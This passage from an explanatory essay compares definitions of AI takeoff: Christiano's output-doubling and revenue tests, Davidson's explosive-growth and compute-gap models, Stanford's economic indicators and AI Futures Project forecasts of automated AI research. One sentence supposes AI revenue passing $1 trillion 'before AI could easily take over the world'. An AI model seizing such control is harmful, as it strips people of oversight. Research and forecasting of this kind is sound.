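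If the percentages apply to the whole world, AI in the scenario produces $36 to $60 trillion a year, which is in the range for a slow takeoff. This test measures AI's output rather than the economy's net gain, so unemployment doesn't affect the result. An economy whose output hasn't grown at all can therefore count as a slow takeoff by this test and a fast one by the first test, provided that explosive growth follows.

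Christiano also uses the test to argue that the evidence so far favours slow takeoff. He assumes that, if takeoff is fast, explosive growth is equally likely to begin at any point on a logarithmic scale between $10 million and $10 trillion of annual economic impact from AI. When AI reached $1 billion a year, which he estimated for 2023, it had passed through two of the six tenfold steps in that range without explosive growth. The chance of this was 4 in 6 if takeoff is fast and 100% if takeoff is slow, so the evidence favours slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2.

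| AI's yearly impact | Steps passed, out of six | Factor in favour of a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2 | 1.5 |
| $100 billion | 4 | 3 |
| $200 billion (late 2026) | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 trillion | 5 | 6 |
| $10 trillion | 6 | fast takeoff ruled out |

Someone who started with even odds between a slow and a fast takeoff should now be about 78 percent confident in a slow one. Someone who started 90 percent confident in a fast takeoff should still be about 72 percent confident in it.

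Christiano concedes that the top of the range could be $100 trillion. This fits his tripling model, where a borderline takeoff begins once AI produces as much as people do, then about $100 trillion a year. With that upper limit, today's factor falls to about 2.6, and AI output of $36 to $60 trillion would give a factor of 16 to 32.

### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that his belief in a fast takeoff doesn't imply any prediction about how much money present systems will make. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which can't be used to predict the half-life of tritium. Nobody concludes that the law implicitly assigns probabilities to every possible half-life, or trusts it less once physicists measure the real one.

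Byrnes thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can work out how to do things it has never learned, will require something importantly different from today's language models. He expects today's kind of AI to level off at an impact no greater than that of the internet or the car, and AGI to arrive later and change the world quickly. He would estimate the revenue of current systems like that of any other software, from what they can do and how large the markets are. He thinks the first billion dollars was never in doubt, because translation alone is a $60 billion industry and people were already using machine translation in the 1990s. He considers the claim that AI will reach $100 trillion the only informative part of Christiano's prediction.

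Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first, because if it did, the takeoff would be slow. He concluded that Byrnes must expect AI's impact to level off, and asked where, and why it could reach $1 trillion but not $10 trillion. He considers a factor of two significant evidence, about as much as one usually gets between realistic views in a messy field. Ten such factors would reduce 99.9 percent confidence to 50 percent, so it would be a mistake to dismiss each one as small.

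Byrnes's argument is stronger at low revenues. The even spread over six tenfold steps is Christiano's own assumption, and people who expect a fast takeoff can reasonably say they always expected AI to earn a few hundred billion dollars. Byrnes's objection gets much weaker as revenue rises. He puts the internet's impact at more than $10 trillion, a figure Christiano disputes. If today's kind of AI came to produce $36 to $60 trillion a year, it would probably have passed the level where Byrnes expects it to stop. But 30 to 50 percent of US output alone would be $9 to $15 trillion, which is close to his estimate for the internet, so he could keep his view.

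The scenario also doesn't specify what kind of AI does the work. If the systems accounting for 40 percent of GDP were already the new kind that Byrnes expects, their output would be no evidence of how large an economic impact weaker AI could have had.

### Short timelines and the four-year doubling

In 2025 and 2026, several AI safety writers argued that world output is now unlikely to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year. They expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a few years, and expect it to double output in a year or less. Weaker systems would have too little time to spread through the economy and double output first.

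If the first one-year doubling starts at the beginning of 2030, the last four-year interval before it runs from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2029. If world output grows by 3 percent in each of 2026 and 2027, it would have to grow by 37 percent a year in 2028 and 2029 to double over that interval.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had a bet on whether AI would win an early gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano said in 2021 that such a win might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. AI won the medal in 2025. In 2026 one writer argued that AI's economic effects were surprisingly small for systems this capable, which fits Yudkowsky's expectations better than Christiano's. Another replied that AI companies' revenue, at about 0.4 percent of US GDP, was already larger than Yudkowsky's view would suggest. The second writer expected AI revenue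 to pass $1 trillion before AI could easily take over the world, and thought $10 trillion was plausible. This is less than Christiano predicted, but on a logarithmic scale it is closer to his view than to Yudkowsky's.

All of this depends on superintelligence arriving soon and raising output quickly. Arrival in the 2040s would leave plenty of time for a four-year doubling. If superintelligence arrives in three years, AI would have to grow from $200 billion to $36 trillion by then, multiplying more than fivefold every year, for the scenario to come first.

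### How the scenario does on each test

AI's share of GDP and the unemployment rate aren't enough to apply either test, because both tests compare explosive growth with what came before it. Christiano assumes that world output will eventually double in a year. If it never does, an economy with AI at 40 percent of GDP hasn't had the takeoff he describes, however many people are out of work.

| The scenario, followed by explosive growth | Doubling test | Impact test |
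|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, with total output flat beforehand | fast | slow |
| Worldwide, with output up 3.5-fold in seven years or less | slow | slow |
| United States only, with little change elsewhere | fast | borderline, at $9 to $15 trillion |

To apply the doubling test, we therefore also need to know whether world output doubles within a year at some point after AI reaches these percentages, and whether it had already doubled over a four-year period by then. The impact test requires only the first of these facts and the size of AI's output.

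## Growth of 30 percent a year, and the indicators used to watch for it

Christiano's one-year doubling is a very demanding threshold, and other writers on AI and growth often use a lower one. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the world economy would grow about ten times as fast as it does now and double in about 2.6 years.

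The term "transformative AI" often means AI that could cause such an acceleration. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used it to mean AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. Other definitions compare AI's effects with those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, without giving a growth rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that output must be 30 percent higher than in *any* earlier year, which rules out recoveries. Suppose mass layoffs cut output to 0.71 of its old level, as in one of the earlier examples, and output returned to the old level a year later. It would have grown by 41 percent in a year, but this wouldn't count as explosive growth.

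Whether the scenario passes the 30 percent test depends on how fast AI's output is growing. If AI produces 40 percent of world output and the rest of the economy stands still, AI's output has to grow by 75 percent in a year for the total to grow by 30 percent. If layoffs shrink the rest of the economy, AI's output has to grow faster than that.

| AI's share of output at the start of the year | AI growth needed if the rest is flat | AI growth needed if the rest shrinks by 10% |
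|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 123% |
| 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% |

Korinek and McKelvey estimated that AI's output in the United States grew by about 140 percent in dollar terms in 2025. If AI's output grew that fast worldwide, at constant prices and with other production flat, total growth would pass 30 percent once AI's share of GDP reached about 21 percent, which is below the scenario's range of 30 to 50 percent. If AI's output grew by 50 percent a year instead, total growth would not reach 30 percent until AI's share was 60 percent, which is above that range.

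The earlier examples give a similar range. With fixed prices, mass unemployment keeps output from rising above 1.4 times its starting level, so growth could reach 30 percent a year only if the change took about 15 months or less. In the example where AI's prices fell and output rose 3.5-fold, growth could reach 30 percent a year even if the change took almost five years. Both figures leave out ordinary growth and assume the change happens worldwide. If it happened only in the United States and other countries kept growing by 3 percent, US output would have to grow by about 110 percent in one year for world output to grow by 30 percent.

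### How AI could speed up growth

More machines can't keep raising output on their own, because people have to use them. In Davidson's example, adding laptops makes workers more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use the extra ones. Long-run growth in income per person therefore depends on better technology, which depends on how many people do research.

For most of history, more output meant more food and a larger population, which had more ideas that raised output again. Davidson reports estimates that world growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Growth in income per person settled at about 2 percent a year.

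Some evidence supports this account. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions isolated from one another and found that their technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BC. Five regions is a small sample, though, and Eurasia may have done well because it had better plants and animals to domesticate. Many economists instead think that growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, for reasons that had little to do with population.

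AI could restore the old feedback loop. If it can do any job a person can, at a lower cost, companies can use their profits to add AI workers. Those workers produce more output, which pays for still more workers. Some do research, which makes the rest more productive. Davidson finds that a wide range of standard growth models lead to explosive growth once capital can replace labour this well. In many of them, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is enough. Most past estimates are below 1, so AI would have to be a much better substitute for people than earlier machines were.

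This loop could produce very fast growth even without better technology. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that invests a share s of its output in AI workers and other capital, where an AI system that does one person's work costs c dollars to build. Their condition for 30 percent growth implies, before depreciation:

growth rate ≈ 0.3 × s × (150,000 / c)^0.7

| Cost of one AI worker | Growth if 20% of output is invested | Growth if 40% is invested |
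|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 30% a year | 60% a year |
| $50,000 | 13% | 26% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 12% |

Their own estimate of the cost is $15,000, the price of enough computing hardware to match a human brain, which they put at a best guess of 10^15 operations a second. They assume that AI software uses this hardware as efficiently as the brain does. A delay of a few years between investing and getting the new workers would reduce growth only slightly.

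These growth rates apply to an economy where AI can do all the work. In the scenario, AI produces at most half of output, so the feedback loop would be weaker.

### How strong the feedback is when AI produces 40 percent of GDP

Erdil and Besiroglu also give a condition for growth to keep accelerating. They write output as:

Y = A × K^β

Here A is the level of technology, and K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers. When K rises by 1 percent, output rises by β percent. Growth accelerates if:

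r + β > 1

The number r measures the returns to research. If research effort grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by r percent a year in the long run. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, so growth accelerates if β is above 0.68. If AI and machines can do everything, β is about 1, because twice as many factories and workers can make twice as much.

In the scenario, people still do some of the work, and investment can't increase their number. We can then use the share of income that goes to capital, including AI, as a rough estimate of β. Suppose almost none of the income from AI's output goes to wages, and workers get 55 percent of the income from everything else.

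| AI's share of GDP | Estimated β | r + β |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 1.05 |

The total passes 1 when AI produces about 42 percent of GDP, near the middle of the scenario's range, but growth accelerates very slowly just above that point. With AI at half of GDP, each doubling of output would raise the growth rate by only about 3 percent, for example from 3 to 3.1 percent a year. With full automation, each doubling would raise it by roughly a fifth.

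The calculation also assumes that investment can increase research as easily as it increases other work. If AI could run factories and offices but couldn't do research, technology would improve no faster than it does now. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and human work is below 1, capital's share of income shrinks as AI becomes more plentiful, which lowers β again.

An economy with AI at 40 percent of GDP therefore wouldn't grow explosively from this feedback alone. AI would also have to keep taking over new tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu treat such automation as a separate route to explosive growth, because automating many tasks within a few years can raise output enormously even if the boost is temporary.

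### Bottlenecks and other objections

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, thinks 30 percent growth is very unlikely. He, Aghion and Charles Jones wrote the paper that applied the cost disease to AI, and his main concern is bottlenecks. For example, an Illinois farmer set a record in 2018 by harvesting 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one combine. But farming makes up only about 2 percent of US GDP, so further improvements there hardly affect the total.

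Jones argues that automating every task might not be enough, because more machines don't always produce more of what people want. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but a million more of them won't get anyone across town faster, and they may add to traffic. Large gains in transport would require inventing much faster vehicles.

Davidson replies that output could rise a great deal before such limits matter. Some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average output per person worldwide is about $10,000. If AI let everyone consume that much, output would rise a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30 percent a year. AI could also provide expert medical advice, teaching or therapy without new roads or buildings, and guide plumbers and factory workers as they work.

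His first example may be too optimistic, because some of what rich people buy is scarce. AI can't give everyone a house on the same beach. The second example is more convincing, but it depends on how much people value an extra hour of advice once they can have as much as they want.

The scenario doesn't settle this disagreement. If AI made up 40 percent of GDP, the cost disease would not yet have reduced its work to a negligible share of spending. But the other 60 percent could consist of the tasks that Jones expects to hold back growth. It would help to know whether AI was still taking over new kinds of work.

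#### Whether 30 percent growth has a precedent

Davidson argues that growth has already risen tenfold twice, from 0.03 to 0.3 percent and then to 3 percent, so another tenfold rise is possible. Jones answers that these ratios depend heavily on the ancient figures, which are poor. If growth was once zero, the ratio is infinite, but that wouldn't mean infinite growth is possible. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about 3 percentage points.

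He also points out that if income per person doubled every two and a half years, people would be about a thousand times richer after 25 years. Americans today are about 100 times richer than people at the edge of starvation, so the economy would have to repeat all of humanity's progress ten times over in that time.

Davidson accepts that the exact ratio is a weak argument. But he imagines an economist in 1600 using Jones's reasoning to wrongly dismiss 3 percent growth, because growth had never risen by more than 0.3 points. The example shows that a lack of precedent isn't enough to rule out 30 percent growth, though it doesn't make such growth likely.

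#### Regulation and resistance

Airlines and pilots don't want their planes and skills to become worthless, and Jones expects people in this position to block change. Governments already struggle to deal with displaced workers at ordinary rates of growth. He adds that most people live in countries that have failed to make full use of existing technology.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives health care as an example. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, but hospitals that want to use it must deal with device rules, malpractice liability, insurers and medical boards. Davidson suggests that AI could do most of the work while a qualified person gives legal approval. Places with looser rules would then prosper, and others would copy them. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent explosive growth, but only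 if countries cooperate for a long time and control many separate developers, even as training AI gets cheaper.

In the scenario, regulation has already failed to keep AI out of 30 to 50 percent of production, but the rest could be the most heavily regulated part of the economy. Mass unemployment might also make voters more willing to restrict AI, even if doing so slowed growth.

#### Materials, energy and experiments

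New factories, mines and power stations take time to build, however many AI systems design them. Experiments take time too. Jones notes that if an AI needs a larger particle collider to test its theory, it will have to wait for people to build one.

Davidson doesn't know how fast an economy could grow before such limits slow it down, but he thinks there is a less than 50 percent chance that some bottleneck prevents 30 percent growth. China's economy grew by almost 10 percent a year for four decades, although it was catching up with richer countries. Some companies grow by 30 percent a year, and bacteria can double in ten minutes, so physics doesn't rule out fast growth in a complex system. But bacteria in a dish soon run out of food, so they are weak evidence that an economy could keep doubling. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth a given limit would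 allow. A shortage of energy, for instance, might cap growth at 10 percent or at 100 percent.

#### Diminishing returns to research

Since the 1940s, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while growth in income per person has stayed the same or slowed, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. The value of 0.32 for r already reflects this. If research became a few times harder than past data suggest, r would fall to around 0.1, and growth would accelerate only if β were above 0.9, which full automation would still achieve but the scenario's percentages would not.

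So far there is little sign that AI has sped up research across the economy. AI Frontiers notes that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, cut the time needed to solve some problems from months to hours. But it also notes that US patents per researcher haven't clearly risen and drug approvals take as long as before. Research often takes years to affect such figures, so they are little help in judging the newest AI systems. AI Frontiers suggests watching whether research output starts to grow with computing power instead of the number of researchers.

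### How likely explosive growth is

Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10 percent. He thinks AI able to replace human workers has a more than 30 percent chance of arriving in time, and, if it does, a more than one in three chance of causing explosive growth. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow, because the population, and with it the number of researchers, will probably grow more slowly.

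Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100, but they warn against putting much confidence in that number. Most economists Davidson cites are far more doubtful. In the survey he considers the most comprehensive, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. However, the experts were not told about earlier accelerations in growth or asked about advanced AI.

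Forecasts for the next decade differ even more. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71 percent in total over ten years, according to AI Frontiers, while one of Korinek's scenarios reaches GDP growth of 18 percent a year. Acemoglu's model limits AI to tasks that account for about 5 percent of output, so an economy with AI at 30 percent of GDP would contradict his view even if it grew slowly. In a newer model, Korinek and colleagues get growth of 15 percent a year, half the explosive rate, in their most extreme case, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

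Davidson estimates a one-in-three chance of explosive growth, assuming AI can do everything a human worker can. The scenario assumes less capable AI, so the chance is probably lower if AI stops at 40 percent of GDP. His estimate becomes more relevant if AI keeps taking over new tasks after reaching that share.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Davidson's definition requires world growth figures, which arrive after the growth has happened. In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six earlier signs of what he called an economic singularity, a point after which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly:

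1. Capital becomes a good substitute for labour, with an elasticity above 1.
2. Productivity growth rises.
3. Capital's share of income rises.
4. The economy uses more and more capital for each dollar of output.
5. Computers and software become a larger part of all capital.
6. Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Davidson agreed that explosive growth was unlikely within about two decades because the signs of it were missing, though he thought rapid progress in machine learning might be an early one.

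Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of these tests every month: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of information technology in capital. It leaves out the first and sixth because there is no reliable, regular data for them, and the fourth because it could move in either direction. Output per dollar of capital might fall if companies build many data centres before these raise output much, but it might rise once machines can run the economy without people.

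They added several other measures, including interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve. All twelve cover only the United States, although Davidson's definition is about world output.

### How the Stanford tracker works

For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight trend line to past data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measure how far the indicator tends to stray from it and for how long. They then simulate many paths after 2019 in which the trend stops in 2010 and the indicator only fluctuates around its 2010 level. They compare the real average over the past year with the simulated results.

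| Where the real figure falls among the simulations | Evidence for an AI-driven transformation |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile or higher | strong |
| 80th to 95th | mild |
| Between the 20th and 80th | neutral |
| 20th or lower | contradictory |

Under this method, a continuing trend counts as evidence. If capital's share of income has risen since the 1990s and keeps rising, it can end up above 95 percent of the simulations without having accelerated. The researchers chose this deliberately because they think a lasting rise is a sign of transformation. But a "strong" reading doesn't mean that AI caused the rise, or even that the rise began after modern AI appeared.

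Some positive readings would also appear by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, about two or three of the twelve indicators would still be at or above the 80th percentile.

In June, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reported strong evidence in two indicators, mild evidence in three and none in seven. By July, the real interest rate had moved from none to mild. The report found no decisive evidence in either month. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both have been rising for a long time, so they are weak evidence of a recent change.

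The researchers originally called this project the Takeoff Tracker and defined takeoff as explosive growth driven by AI. They later renamed it the Transformation Tracker. When the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reissued its June note in August, it replaced "takeoff" with "transformation" and kept the same results. The researchers now define transformative AI as a change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution, but much faster. They describe growth that doesn't need human labour as one important example, so their definition also allows for transformations with slower growth.

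Productivity is the most disputed indicator. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab, estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He argued that companies were starting to benefit from investing in AI (The Decoder, *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*). The article notes that spending on data centres may have driven the economic growth behind his estimate, and that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI. His own lab's tracker shows no break in productivity growth. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI has had little effect on productivity so far. The researchers think the recent improvement probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

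### The scenario on the twelve indicators

Suppose the scenario happens in the United States, with AI at 40 percent of GDP and unemployment at 40 percent. In one version, AI replaces workers over ten years but total output is no higher than it would have been without AI. In another, output rises 3.5-fold in five years. The last two columns show how each indicator would probably change.

| Indicator | July 2026 reading | Output no higher than without AI | Output up 3.5-fold in five years |
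|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | neutral | no change | up |
| Growth of total factor productivity | neutral | up or down | up |
| Growth of output per hour worked | neutral | up | up |
| 10-year real interest rate | mild | up or down | up |
| Capital's share of income | strong | up | up |
| Capital's share in making electronics | neutral | up if AI replaces workers there | up if AI replaces workers there |
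| Highest capital share of any industry | neutral | may not change | probably up |
| Computing equipment as a share of all equipment | mild | up | up |
| Software as a share of software and research | mild | probably up | probably up |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | strong | unclear | unclear |
| Growth of energy use | neutral | little change | up |
| Growth of electricity generation | mild | up | up |

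Output per hour rises even if AI adds nothing to total output, because 60 people now produce what 100 did before. If each works the same hours as before, output per hour is 1.67 times as high. This adds about 5 percentage points a year to productivity growth if the change takes ten years, or 1.7 points a year if it takes thirty. Capital's share of income also rises, from 45 to 67 percent.

Total factor productivity is the part of growth that changes in labour and capital can't explain. In the first version, it would rise only if replacing the workers took little new capital, and it would fall if the country needed more than about 50 percent extra capital to produce the same output.

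Real interest rates could also go either way. People who expect to be much richer want to save less now, and companies that expect high profits want to borrow, which pushes rates up. But if output stagnates, people who fear losing their jobs may save more, and income will shift to owners, who tend to save more of it. The extra savings could push rates down even while companies borrow heavily to build data centres.

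Half of the indicators could therefore point towards transformation even if growth did not increase. Output growth would determine whether the scenario was close to Davidson's definition, but US growth could be used to judge this only to the extent that it reflected growth elsewhere.

Capital's share of spending on electronics would help show whether fast growth was likely to continue. The researchers follow each dollar spent on electronics through the whole supply chain and calculate how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. A share of 100 percent would mean machines could make more machines without human labour, which the feedback loop between output and AI workers requires. In July, this share was flat or falling slightly. If AI made up 40 percent of GDP but people still did much of the work of making chips, a shortage of workers could limit how quickly companies added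 more AI.

Unemployment isn't among the twelve indicators, and explosive growth doesn't require it. Mass unemployment would most affect two of the twelve, capital's share of income and output per hour worked, but both can also rise when everyone keeps their job and AI makes them more productive.

The lab tracks jobs separately, using payroll data from 25,000 US firms. Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with 2.0 percent in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2.0 percent in the least exposed. These figures could give an early warning of the scenario, but they wouldn't capture all of it, because the sample includes only firms that stayed in the data for the whole five years. It would leave out a company that went bankrupt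 and laid off all its workers.

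## Takeoff as the time between two levels of AI capability

Some definitions of takeoff are based only on what AI can do, not on economic growth. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff slow if this takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days.

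Christiano uses the same words differently. Suppose AI went from human level to superintelligence in six months, and world output then doubled in one year without first having doubled over a four-year period. Christiano would call this takeoff fast, and Bostrom would call it moderate.

An economy with AI at 40 percent of GDP may not have begun a takeoff in Bostrom's sense. Thousands of specialised systems could produce that much even if none of them could learn an unfamiliar job as a person can. As a precedent, Davidson suggests that machines may already do more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700, when most people farmed, though the methods behind those machines were far from human-level AI.

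Superintelligence could also arrive while AI's share of GDP is still around 1 percent, if the company that built it used it only for its own research. The scenario is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeoff as Bostrom defines it. To apply his definition, we would need to know when AI matched people at most kinds of thinking and when it far surpassed them.

### From 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them

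Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. In his 2023 summary for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, he explains that he chose this earlier starting point because he thinks the main disagreement is about what happens before human-level AI.

A cognitive task is any work that a person does with their brain or could do remotely. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at a leak and deciding how to fix it, but not turning the wrench.

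"Could readily" means that it would be profitable for organisations to adapt their software and working methods to the AI, and that they could do so within a year if they made it a priority. *Automating* a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. An AI accountant as good as any human wouldn't meet this standard if the world's chips could run only ten copies of it. A task that meets these conditions counts even if people still do all of it.

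Davidson admits that starting at 20 percent is fairly arbitrary. He thinks 5 percent would be too low, because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes such as self-driving cars, and 50 percent too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then.

### The gap in effective compute

To estimate how long the transition would take, Davidson uses *effective compute*, the computing that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms get the same result from a tenth of the computing, the same hardware provides ten times as much effective compute. For the largest training run at any time:

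effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent

His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, which suggests a small gap if chimpanzees couldn't do even 20 percent of our tasks. But AI has large advantages in some kinds of work, such as memorising facts, and few in others, so it could reach 20 percent through the tasks that are easy for it and still be far from 100 percent.

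In Davidson's simplest calculation, people do all the research and effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A more careful version with extra bottlenecks gives 12 years. That falls to about five when he lets AI do part of the research on software and chips.

AI shortens the interval because it frees researchers to do other work. If AI takes over 20 percent of the tasks in AI research, people can spend all their time on the other 80 percent and finish about 1.25 times as fast. Davidson estimates a speed-up of roughly 1.3 times, or 1.8 times if AI does 40 percent of the tasks. Faster research then produces AI that can do more of the research. Davidson thinks AI research may be easier to automate than most other work, so this speed-up could be well under way before AI can do 20 percent of tasks across the economy.

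After running the model with many combinations of assumptions, he gets a median of about three years. If AI improves smoothly, he puts the chance of a takeoff in under one year at about 15 percent, and in under five years at about 60 percent. His overall estimates also allow for sudden jumps in capability and for delays the model omits:

| Length of takeoff | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% |
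| Under 1 year | 25% |
| Under 3 years | 50% |
| Under 10 years | 80% |
| Under 20 years | 90% |

These figures assume that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and Davidson warned that they were still changing a lot. The figures also depend heavily on how hard such AI is to build. If it needed 100,000 times less computation than his median estimate, he would put the chance of a takeoff in under a year at 40 percent.

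Davidson also estimates Bostrom's interval. He expects superintelligence less than a year after AI can do all cognitive tasks, because such AI would make software research more than ten times as productive. Bostrom would call this a moderate takeoff unless it took only days.

### Where 30 to 50 percent falls

If AI could readily do 30 to 50 percent of cognitive tasks, it would be inside Davidson's interval. This would be part of a complete takeoff only if AI later became able to do the remaining tasks. If AI stayed at 50 percent because it lacked the abilities those tasks required, the takeoff would have started but never finished.

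But AI's share of GDP can differ a lot from its share of tasks. Davidson assumes that world GDP is about $100 trillion and that workers receive half of it, so 20 percent of their work is worth about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of GDP. By the same calculation, AI that earned 30 to 50 percent of GDP in place of workers would be doing 60 to 100 percent of the work people used to be paid for. If AI's share of GDP also includes the contribution of the offices and machines it uses, 30 to 50 percent of GDP could mean 30 to 50 percent of the work. Falling prices would raise the share of tasks again, as in the earlier example where AI had to do 68 percent of the original tasks to reach 40 percent of GDP.

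The time left in the takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows. If every tenfold increase adds 20 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do, the takeoff from 20 to 100 percent requires four such increases, and three remain when AI can do 40 percent. Davidson thinks effective compute will probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and could grow a hundredfold. The rest of the takeoff would last about 4.3 years at fivefold growth and 1.5 years at hundredfold growth.

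### From an automated coder to superintelligence

Progress since 2023 has been faster than Davidson assumed. With newer data, his model predicts that AI will first be able to do all cognitive tasks in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo. The group's own model follows AI research inside a leading company through five milestones.

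| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
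| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is ahead of the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group measures takeoff as the time from the automated coder to superintelligence. After AI has taken over coding, progress depends mostly on *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions and experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding helps less and less, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run every experiment it can write. Better taste still helps because it makes each experiment more useful.

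AI with better taste does better research, which produces AI with even better taste. But new ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of research speed could take less or more time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70 percent as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 1.6 years. If each takes 20 percent longer, ten doublings take about 13 years.

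The slower case matches the median result of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, when only research taste improves. Doublings get shorter in 38 percent of his simulations. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which makes takeoff faster in both cases.

In December 2025, Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of an automated coder, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive within three years. His model alone gave 26 and 43 percent. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy.

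Kokotajlo's version of the model gives a takeoff of about one year. He assumes that AI's research taste improves faster than Lifland assumes. Lifland reports in a comment for the AI Futures Project that changing only this assumption to his own value lengthens Kokotajlo's takeoff to 1.75 years. Both values rely heavily on judgement because nobody has yet observed AI improving itself without human researchers.

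### How the forecasts changed in 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) accounted for the time needed to retrain AI before it can benefit from new algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government or company that deliberately slowed development would delay every milestone.

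Their expectations changed much more in November. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. The researchers estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

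Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November at under 4 percent. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and together they imply a considerable chance that less than a year will separate the two milestones.

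These forecasts depend heavily on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report, saying it could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may miss harder parts of research. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites some separate evidence, preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with verifiable answers.

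Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why their model didn't predict METR's result. Until they do, the model's estimates of how long takeoff will last deserve less confidence too.

### A takeoff that is over before the scenario begins

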